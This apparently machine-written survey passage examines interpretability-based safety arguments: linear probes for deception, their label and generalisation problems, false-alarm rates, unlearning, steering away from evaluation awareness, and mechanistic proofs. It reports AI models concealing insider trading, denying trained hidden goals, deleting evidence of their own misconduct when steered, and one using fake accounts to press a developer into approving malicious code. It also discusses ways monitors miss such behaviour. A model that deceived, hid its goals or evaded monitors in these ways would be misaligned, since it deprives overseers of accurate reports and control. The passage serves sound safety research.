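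Unlike her, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. But they share her concern about the stream. Because components share its limited dimensions, the weights can connect two components strongly even if they never interact in real text. Anthropic's researchers found that many such connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. A researcher could therefore label two neurons correctly, see a large weight from one to the other, and still infer a step that the model never takes.

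## Safety arguments that rely on detecting a direction

A safety monitor can work without a full explanation of a model if one reading from the activations reliably accompanies something dangerous, such as an attempt to deceive the user. A linear probe uses activations that the model already produces and adds little computation, so developers could in principle check every response. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the case for such tools. Unless developers can detect deception, they can't trust a model's behaviour in safety tests to show how it will behave elsewhere.

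The argument for a deception monitor goes roughly like this:

1. The model represents deception along a direction.
2. The probe has found that direction, rather than the direction of something that usually accompanies deception.
3. The direction means the same thing in deployment as it did in testing.
4. A monitor that reads the direction will therefore catch deception.

### A probe for strategic deception

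The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each simple fact appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the two cases using activations on the words of the fact. The last five tokens are excluded, so the input might cover "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. The probe is meant to detect the intention to deceive rather than falsehood.

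Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on much richer scenarios, in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

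A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, replicated the method and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the monitor judges the average score of a whole response. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive responses in a role-playing test instead of 96%. The probe had still found a real signal, because its AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

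### Examples that are hard to label

All these figures depend on correctly labelled responses. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Strategic deception is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so the label is a claim about what the model believes and wants.

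Some misleading behaviour involves no attempt to deceive. A stick insect deceives predators without intending anything, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may simply be reacting to the name. Role-play is another problem. One prompt in MASK, a popular honesty benchmark, casts the model as a guard at a secret facility who must answer the President's questions about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach in the style of a novel, describing the guard's rigid posture and concealed adrenaline. MASK would count this as dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction. The insider-trading scenario has a similar weakness, because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

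A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They think Gemini had come to believe the claim and so was not lying.

These doubts affect many labels in practice. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples of lies and honest answers, then had GPT-5 re-examine them with full information about each case. About 25% of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on part of another benchmark, and the results contradicted 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels.

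One remedy is to label a response as deceptive only if the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. For current models this is often sound. But every deceptive example then contains explicit talk of deception, so a probe that detects such talk would appear to detect deception. Cooney and colleagues describe a more general circularity. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first show that it believes something other than what it says, which is already a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test only on lies that some method can already expose.

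*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the problem by training probes to detect an easier target, knowing falsehoods. These are mostly statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript, such as the output of a tool. Anyone can check whether a statement is labeled correctly by reading the text, and the paper estimates that only 0.74% of its labels are wrong. However, this target leaves out intent and statements that are true but misleading.

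### Whether lies have anything in common inside the model

Even with perfect labels, a probe might have nothing to find. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may play such moves often without any internal feature for them, because each one comes out of a separate search. Deception could likewise be a pattern in behaviour with no common cause inside the model. The paper says researchers need to resolve the gap between describing a model's intentions and describing its algorithms before they build a detector.

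Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. For nine of the ten, a linear probe trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest, so a direction is easy to find for each dataset, but it was much harder to find one that worked for all of them. The Apollo probe's standard pair of instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative pair gave 0.721. Using the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, though those pairs were picked after seeing the scores. On one set of questions about known facts, the probe scored 0.374 with the standard pair, which is worse than guessing, and 0.697 with a pair about lying under pressure.

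Lie detectors can generalize poorly even when they are not restricted to linear directions. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B itself to answer whether it had lied, which allows a detector of almost any form. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other types. Detectors seemed to transfer when two settings were similar. Training on false denials of one ability helped detect deliberately weak chess play, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

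Training probes on a larger and more varied dataset seems to help a great deal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources, then tested them on AI agents that did a legitimate computing task while secretly pursuing a second task. In one set of environments, their strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor given only the agent's actions. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the text monitors were not given the system prompt that assigned the secret task, but the activations could carry information from it. Even so, the agents' behaviour was very unlike most of the training data, and the probes' performance was still improving at the largest amount of data.

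Some of these probes are small networks that combine activations from several layers and many tokens, rather than single directions. On most of the larger models, an average of simple linear probes did nearly as well, but on Kimi K3 it scored 0.89 while the more complex probes scored 0.98. A defender of monitoring can therefore drop the claim that deception has a direction and claim only that many kinds of lie share some pattern a probe can detect. This weaker claim now has good support for knowing falsehoods.

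### Truth, obedience and the wording of a prompt

A truth probe may detect the expected answer instead of the true one, as Lampinen and colleagues' first probe apparently did before "opposite day" exposed it. Let t be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let c be 1 if the answer complies with the instructions and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the probe's score is

score = a·t + b·c

If t equals c in every training example, the score is (a + b)t, so training can make a + b large but doesn't determine a and b separately. When the instructions call for a false answer, c = −t and the score becomes (a − b)t. A probe with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 therefore classifies every training example correctly but gets every example where c = −t wrong. Patching along the probe's direction might not reveal the mistake, because a patch can also change the output through a pathway that the model never uses.

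*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports almost exactly this pattern. Truth probes trained only where the model complied scored close to zero on tests where probes trained on a mixture of contexts scored 1.000. This also happened with a model that had learned to answer falsely because training rewarded false answers. Someone with only the first kind of probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth.

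von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such confusions in published probes. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so truth and compliance point in opposite directions. The researchers also had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B include these:

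| What the probe learned from | Characters' false answers against the assistant's true ones | Same answers, all placed after the character's prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest chat responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
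| Facts, including cases with instructions to answer falsely (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the first column of scores, a probe could succeed just by detecting which system prompt the model had received. That clue is absent in the second column, where two of the probes score below chance.

The new probe's perfect score on compliance isn't surprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to break that link. Its success with the characters is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters. There are probably other confusions that nobody has named yet. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for known confusions, but 0.171 on the characters once all the answers followed the same prompt.

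Probe performance also depends heavily on the training prompt. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the pair of instructions used in the prompt explained about 71% of the variation in performance, while the layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured this dependence for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The usual method computes a direction by taking the average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and kept the task text identical. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had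 an average cosine similarity of 0.37.

The low cosine matters here because the two directions also gave different readings. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, awareness of being tested appeared to rise with model size under some prompt pairs and fall under others. Model identity accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. The study covered small models and one concept, so the percentages may not carry over to deception probes in larger models. But the result is a reason to worry about comparisons between models that use a single pair of prompts.

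### From the test set to deployment

A probe that passes all these tests could still fail in use. The meaning of a direction can change during a conversation, as it did for Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probe, and a lie that a model learned to tell in training may differ from one it was prompted to tell.

Cooney and colleagues studied this second difference by training 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it. One invents academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Their version of the Apollo probe scored 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on the trained ones.

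The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times out of four. Much of the failure therefore came from a misplaced threshold. Training may not be the only cause. When the researchers prompted an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the probe did no better than guessing there too.

Newer probes do much better. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the earlier study, and reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five. When two models gave the same denial, which was true of one and false of the other, a probe could tell them apart, which no monitor that reads only the text could do. But a much simpler method did about as well overall. The researchers asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities of the possible replies,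 which gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

The eighth model shows a harder problem. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to deny this when asked. It behaved normally with free users. For business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while flagging 2% of honest ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials when the model made them to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts with free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe was accurate in both cases, but an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would still miss the hidden goal.

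### Why misuse is easier

Probes already help guard against misuse, meaning attempts by users to get dangerous help from a model. In 2026 both Google DeepMind and Anthropic described probes for production systems. According to a review of this work by Hollinsworth and colleagues, some of the new designs are meant to stay reliable on very long inputs, and others combine activations across layers and score text as the model produces it. Anthropic's system passes suspicious conversations to a classifier that uses more compute, instead of relying on the probe alone.

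In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of probes trained to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Plain linear probes remained nearly perfect on new kinds of data. Probes restricted to a few features from a sparse autoencoder did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data. A plain probe can use any direction in the activations, including ones the autoencoder failed to learn.

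Misuse is easier to detect mainly because it is easier to label. People can usually read a message and agree on whether it asks for help with a weapon, without knowing what the model believes. Developers can collect thousands of examples, pay testers to write more, count how many the probe misses, and retrain it. They can also count false alarms on ordinary traffic. Whether the probe detects harmful intent or something close to it matters little, as long as the error rates stay acceptable and someone keeps checking them.

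Smith and colleagues make a similar point about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy can mislead people, but developers can measure it in a model's behaviour and reduce it with ordinary training. Strategic deception is different because a model that recognised the test might behave well throughout it.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad cases and flags 1% of good ones, and one case in 10,000 is bad. Among a million cases, the expected numbers are:

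| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 |
| Good | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The probe raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 (0.94%) are correct. False alarms on the common kind of case far outnumber real detections, as they did for the judge that had to predict when a rarely active neuron fires.

This many false alarms can be acceptable when the probe is used as a filter. The probe has reduced a million cases to about 10,000, which a slower, more expensive check can examine. If that check had the same error rates as the probe and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 90 bad cases and 100 good ones, so nearly half the remaining alarms would be correct. Real checks probably share some mistakes, for example on fiction about crime, so the true proportion would be lower. The probe would be a poor basis for blocking users or shutting down a model without further checks, since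 about 99% of those actions would be mistaken.

A monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm during a longer task. If it flags 1% of an agent's honest steps and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 39% of honest 50-step runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in real deployments, but still strongly recommend probes for monitoring potentially risky models.

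A proof of safety depends on how rarely a case is bad when the probe raises no alarm. In the table, only five of the 989,906 unflagged cases are bad, or about one in 198,000. The rate was already one in 10,000 before anyone ran the probe, and the twentyfold improvement comes entirely from the assumption that the probe catches 95% of bad cases. For misuse, developers can estimate that percentage from labelled attacks and keep updating it. They can't do this for strategic deception by a highly capable model, because they have no representative sample of it.

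Repeated chances to catch the model don't necessarily solve this. If a harmful plan took three steps and the probe had an independent 5% chance of missing each one, it would miss the whole plan only once in 8,000 times. But if it missed the first step because the model had adopted a character the probe can't read, it would probably miss the other two for the same reason.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that detectors will contribute useful evidence to a wider audit, even if they respond to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope, which they consider far beyond current methods, is that detectors will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a certain goal". Even with a better detector, such a claim would require evidence that models behave in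 the detector's tests as they do in deployment, and that the lies in those tests are at least as hard to detect as the ones that training a frontier model might produce.

The Bird Labs model had a hidden goal, but with free users the probe flagged 2% of its denials, at a threshold that also flags 2% of honest answers. An auditor who saw no alarm would therefore have no more reason to think the model safe than before running the probe.

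## Safety arguments that rely on having inspected or edited the model

An auditor who concludes that a model is safe because a probe detected nothing is arguing from absence. The same argument can be based on any inspection of a model's internals, and two related arguments are based on having changed them. All three arguments depend on an assumption about how completely some functional story describes the model.

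| Argument | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| We looked inside and found nothing dangerous | The inspection would have found anything dangerous |
| We removed the dangerous knowledge | No other part of the model holds that knowledge |
| We switched off the model's sense of being tested and it still behaved well | The intervention removed that sense completely and changed nothing else |

None of these premises, in their strict form, is known to hold for any current language model. But each argument may still support a weaker conclusion, because a developer who claims less can rely on weaker premises.

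### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and that an inspection finds half of such problems and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a problem, and the inspection misses 50 of them. The 900 sound models also pass. So 50 of the 950 models that pass have a problem, or about 5.3%.

In general, if p is the chance of a problem beforehand and s is the share of problems that the inspection finds, the chance after a clean result is

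p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Starting from 10%, the result depends on s as follows:

| Share of problems found | Chance of a problem after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

An inspection that finds no problems is some evidence of safety in every row. But to get the risk below one in 1,000, a developer needs an inspection that finds more than 99% of problems, which nearly requires a complete account of the model.

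Repeating the inspection may not help much. Clean results from two independent inspections that each find half of all problems would lower the risk to 2.7%. But suppose the method is equally likely to find 90% or 10% of problems of this kind, and nobody knows which. One clean result still gives 5.3%, but a second only lowers this to 4.4%, because a problem that escaped once is probably of a kind the method is bad at finding.

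Researchers can estimate s by planting problems in models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and had other researchers try to discover it. Enough experiments like this would give a detection rate for planted goals. The rate could be much lower for goals that arise by accident in ordinary training, and nobody has a sample of such goals to measure it with, as is also the case for strategic deception.

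Inspection can also miss things for several specific reasons. Sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare features, and according to Google DeepMind, their approximation error shows no sign of disappearing. Self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret. Features may be spread over several layers. Much of what matters in current models happens over long chains of reasoning and many tool calls, and an explanation of one prediction covers very little of that.

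### Removing knowledge

Removing a dangerous fact takes more than a successful edit, because some users will look for whatever the edit leaves behind.

A removed answer can come back when a question is worded differently. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 3 points higher than the next-best answer, and an edit like ROME's lowers its score by 5, leaving it 2 points behind. The edit applies in full only to the wording that produced its key. If a differently worded question has a key that gets 40% of the change, the dangerous answer loses only 2 points and is still ahead by 1.

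Patil, Hase and Bansal tested whether editing a model removes a fact from it in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023). They used editing methods, including ROME, to delete facts from models such as GPT-J, then tried to recover them by rephrasing the question or by reading candidate answers from the middle layers. They recovered supposedly deleted facts 38% of the time. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was in a short list of candidates. This standard is generous for trivia questions but reasonable for passwords, because an attacker can try each candidate.

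Unlearning methods train a model to lose a whole body of knowledge instead of editing one place, so they don't depend on a claim about where that knowledge is stored. But a safety argument based on unlearning still requires that the knowledge is gone. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested this by retraining models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asking about other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. The retraining had not taught them these facts, so the information must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

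Most of the evidence therefore suggests that these methods hide knowledge more than they delete it. Hiding it can still be worthwhile when users reach the model only through a company's servers and can't retrain it. If anyone can download the weights, a claim that the knowledge was removed has to hold up after retraining. A failed attempt to recover the knowledge doesn't prove that it's gone, since a better attack might succeed.

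Interpretability research has not yet produced a cleaner way to remove knowledge from a model. Google DeepMind reports poor results from using sparse autoencoders for unlearning. A developer who keeps dangerous material out of the training data does not have to assume anything about where the model stores it, though the model might still infer some of it or get it from a prompt.

### Switching off the sense of being tested

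The steering argument has the best-documented example. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, describes 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. In one, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window when nobody was logging its actions. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios, but in over 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use.

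The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent this suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. One, for example, was the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each vector in turn, at every token.

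All 14 steering interventions made the model mention tests significantly less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. For most, the misbehavior rate stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

As a control, the researchers steered along ten random autoencoder features of the same strength. These reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misbehaviour, which is fairly good evidence that the effect did not come just from disturbing the model.

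The effect varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the sabotage scenarios, "a few percent" means one or a few cases, whereas Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in more than 40%. Anthropic also tried the interventions on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training. That version misbehaved more when steered, sometimes more than Sonnet 4. It seems fair to conclude, as Anthropic did, that only part of the apparent improvement during training came from the model recognising tests.

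Google DeepMind's essay gives a simpler account, in which the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, and steering revealed a misbehaviour rate of about 8%. That was the highest rate for any of 14 vectors on one test. This account fits the financial-crime scenarios poorly, because the model seldom mentioned a test there and behaved well with or without steering. The essay does acknowledge that side effects are hard to rule out.

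### What the vector might leave out or add

The steered model might still behave well because the vector removes too little of its awareness of being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't notice a test and never when it does. If steering removes the awareness in only 30% of runs, researchers will see misbehaviour in 3% of runs and underestimate the real rate by more than a factor of three. They can't correct for this by counting how often the model mentions tests, because it may recognise a test without saying so.

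Sonnet 4.5 may have recognized a test without saying so. In the scenario with the maintenance window, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When it was steered away from the vector for "undergoing testing", it deleted them. If the vector's label is accurate, the original refusal depended partly on an unstated suspicion that it was being tested.

A steering vector can also have unintended effects. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for it. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put it in a mode where it takes every available action without much thought, or may have damaged its reasoning. Random vectors are a good control for general damage of this kind, but not for the possibility that the chosen vector combines awareness of tests with something else that keeps the model honest.

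The "fake or suspicious content" feature may combine recognising tests with recognising wrongdoing. It is active on false statements and raises the probability of words such as "fraud". Suppressing it might make a model less likely to notice a test, which is the effect the safety argument needs, but also less likely to notice a fraud. Anthropic considers such mixtures unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't appear to be about ethics. In one longer test, the model with this feature suppressed used private data while stating that it was violating policy, so it recognised the wrongdoing in at least that case.

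These two errors push the result in opposite directions, so a steered test gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on misbehaviour in real use. The choice of steering strength adds to the uncertainty, because the researchers adjusted it by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent, and excluded garbled transcripts.

To check whether the features matter without steering, Anthropic ran the earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 scenarios. Among runs with no mention of a test, the features' activity predicted good or bad behaviour slightly better than chance. Awareness of tests therefore probably affects natural behaviour a little, but these features explain only a small part of the variation. The card also points out that recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles, so the model needn't be scheming.

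Even with a perfect vector, a small sample limits what the test can show. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent scenarios without a failure. A clean result on 100 prompts therefore cannot rule out a 1% failure rate, let alone the much lower rates that matter for a model with millions of users.

### The newest system cards

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment in a later system card, and its recent models have made the problem more pressing. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Tests can largely be distinguished from real use in its internal representations. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

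Anthropic used interpretability tools to measure evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator used the tools to examine each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

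A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete action. But as cheema complains, the card gives little idea of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The 43% is compatible with a model becoming more careful when it suspects a test, which would make its test results too good, or deciding that nothing is real and acting recklessly, which would make them too bad.

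In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. A steering method whose effects were known and limited to the intended change could settle such a question, but existing methods can only make one explanation more or less likely.

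### METR's review of the low-risk claim

Developers seldom base a safety case only on evidence from inside the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One claim is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across most situations without the company knowing. For this second claim, the report cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, details of how the company trained these models, and an alignment assessment.

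The Sonnet 4.5 card reports its work on the model's internals in the alignment assessment, so such evidence would naturally enter the argument there. The *Risk Report* lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

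METR's agreement therefore depended little, if at all, on evidence from inside the models. Such evidence is mostly about what a model is inclined to do, whereas METR agreed mainly because of limits on what the models are able to do. Internal evidence could in principle support that reason too, by exposing a model that hides its abilities, but only if the inspection were good at finding hidden abilities. An argument from limited capabilities also gets weaker as models become more capable.

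Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR says it made no redactions and changed none of its conclusions in response to the company.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving the models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, which have no obvious connection to interpretability.

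### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether to improve these arguments by understanding models more completely or by making better use of partial understanding. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, takes the second view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doubts that interpretability, or any other current approach, can show with high confidence that a very capable model is not deceptive. He still wants to use interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because it may fail in different cases than behavioural tests do.

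According to podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary of an interview that summer, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. If this meant finding 81% of hidden problems, an inspection that found none would lower a 10% risk to about 2%. That is a useful reduction, but it assumes that dangerous thoughts are as easy to detect as ordinary ones.

DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and now chooses problems whose solutions it can test on current models. The December 2025 essay says that the team was disappointed with its progress towards that goal, while newer models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested. It recommends trying simple methods like prompting and probing before more elaborate ones.

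The Sonnet 4.5 work is the essay's main example because the best vector there came from simply comparing two prompts. Autoencoders came closer to matching this method than Google DeepMind suggests. In the longer audits, an autoencoder feature was one of the two vectors that increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this approach will crowd out understanding, because interpretability work must beat methods that don't have its overhead, so the projects that survive are those that improve a score, whether or not they explain anything. This objection has some force for the three arguments here, since a vector can do very well at changing behaviour on a chosen task without giving any assurance that it changes nothing else. But DeepMind's essay also accepts tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop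 a behaviour, and those would count against a false explanation.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change, moving from a long-term plan to decompose models fully to research likely to affect safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which could make their written reasoning less informative and their activations more valuable to read. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

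Another reason is that models have already misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Investigators usually want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Interpretability can answer this more easily than it can prove that a model has no unknown problems, because investigators know which transcript to examine and can test several explanations of one event. Lindsey also keeps basic research on how models think and how training generalises among the team's priorities, so the change is only partial.

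*Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on full reverse engineering, including Bushnaq, Sharkey, Geiger and Chris Olah. It lists their target as the worst case. That fits the inspection calculation, since a clean result could be strong evidence against a rare and well-hidden problem only if the account of the model were nearly complete. DeepMind's team thinks the next researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere, but doesn't claim that this work should stop.

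In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts defends the field against people who dismiss it altogether. He rejects the claim that networks are too complex to understand, arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on the harder task of understanding living things. He also rejects the claim that interpretability never improves anything, saying that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for other kinds of language model.

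Potts concedes much more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing training and prompts. As far as the public knows, no circuit or direction played any part. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to. The Sonnet 4.5 card, published the following month, is a better candidate because work on the model's internals changed how much one should trust a set of tests.

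Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave and invest in interpretability for the longer term. He expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. His position is close to Nanda's, although he also advises the field to rely less on safety to justify its work.

### Proofs from a mechanistic account

The strictest standard proposed so far is to turn an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof about its performance, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They propose that a good explanation should make the proof shorter. Anyone can prove a network's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but that proof uses no understanding of the network and quickly becomes too long to carry out.

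The models were tiny transformers, with one attention head and no MLP layer, trained to name the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so running them all is feasible and gives the exact accuracy. In the explanation, which is a version of the lookup story, the head attends most to the largest number and copies it. A proof can use this by checking how much more the head attends to the larger number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs. It must then show that the effects the story leaves out are too small to change the answer.

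Gross and colleagues applied 102 proof strategies to 151 of these models, each giving a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to the network gave better guarantees. A vague or partly false explanation weakens the guarantee, because the proof has to allow for every case in which the network might depart from it. This test is much harder to pass by luck than a patching experiment on sample inputs.

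The main obstacle was noise. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each between −0.1 and 0.1. In practice they mostly cancel, and their sum is usually below 1. But a short proof can't assume that they cancel, so it has to allow for a total of 10, which may be larger than the signal. The guarantee is then useless, even though the explanation is nearly right. Checking each combination of effects would fix this, but would make the proof long again.

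Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied it to an MLP layer trained to add numbers on a clock face, and showed that the neurons together approximate an integral. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine permutations of five objects. Its explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks trained. Explanations from earlier papers on the same task had seemed convincing but gave no useful guarantee.

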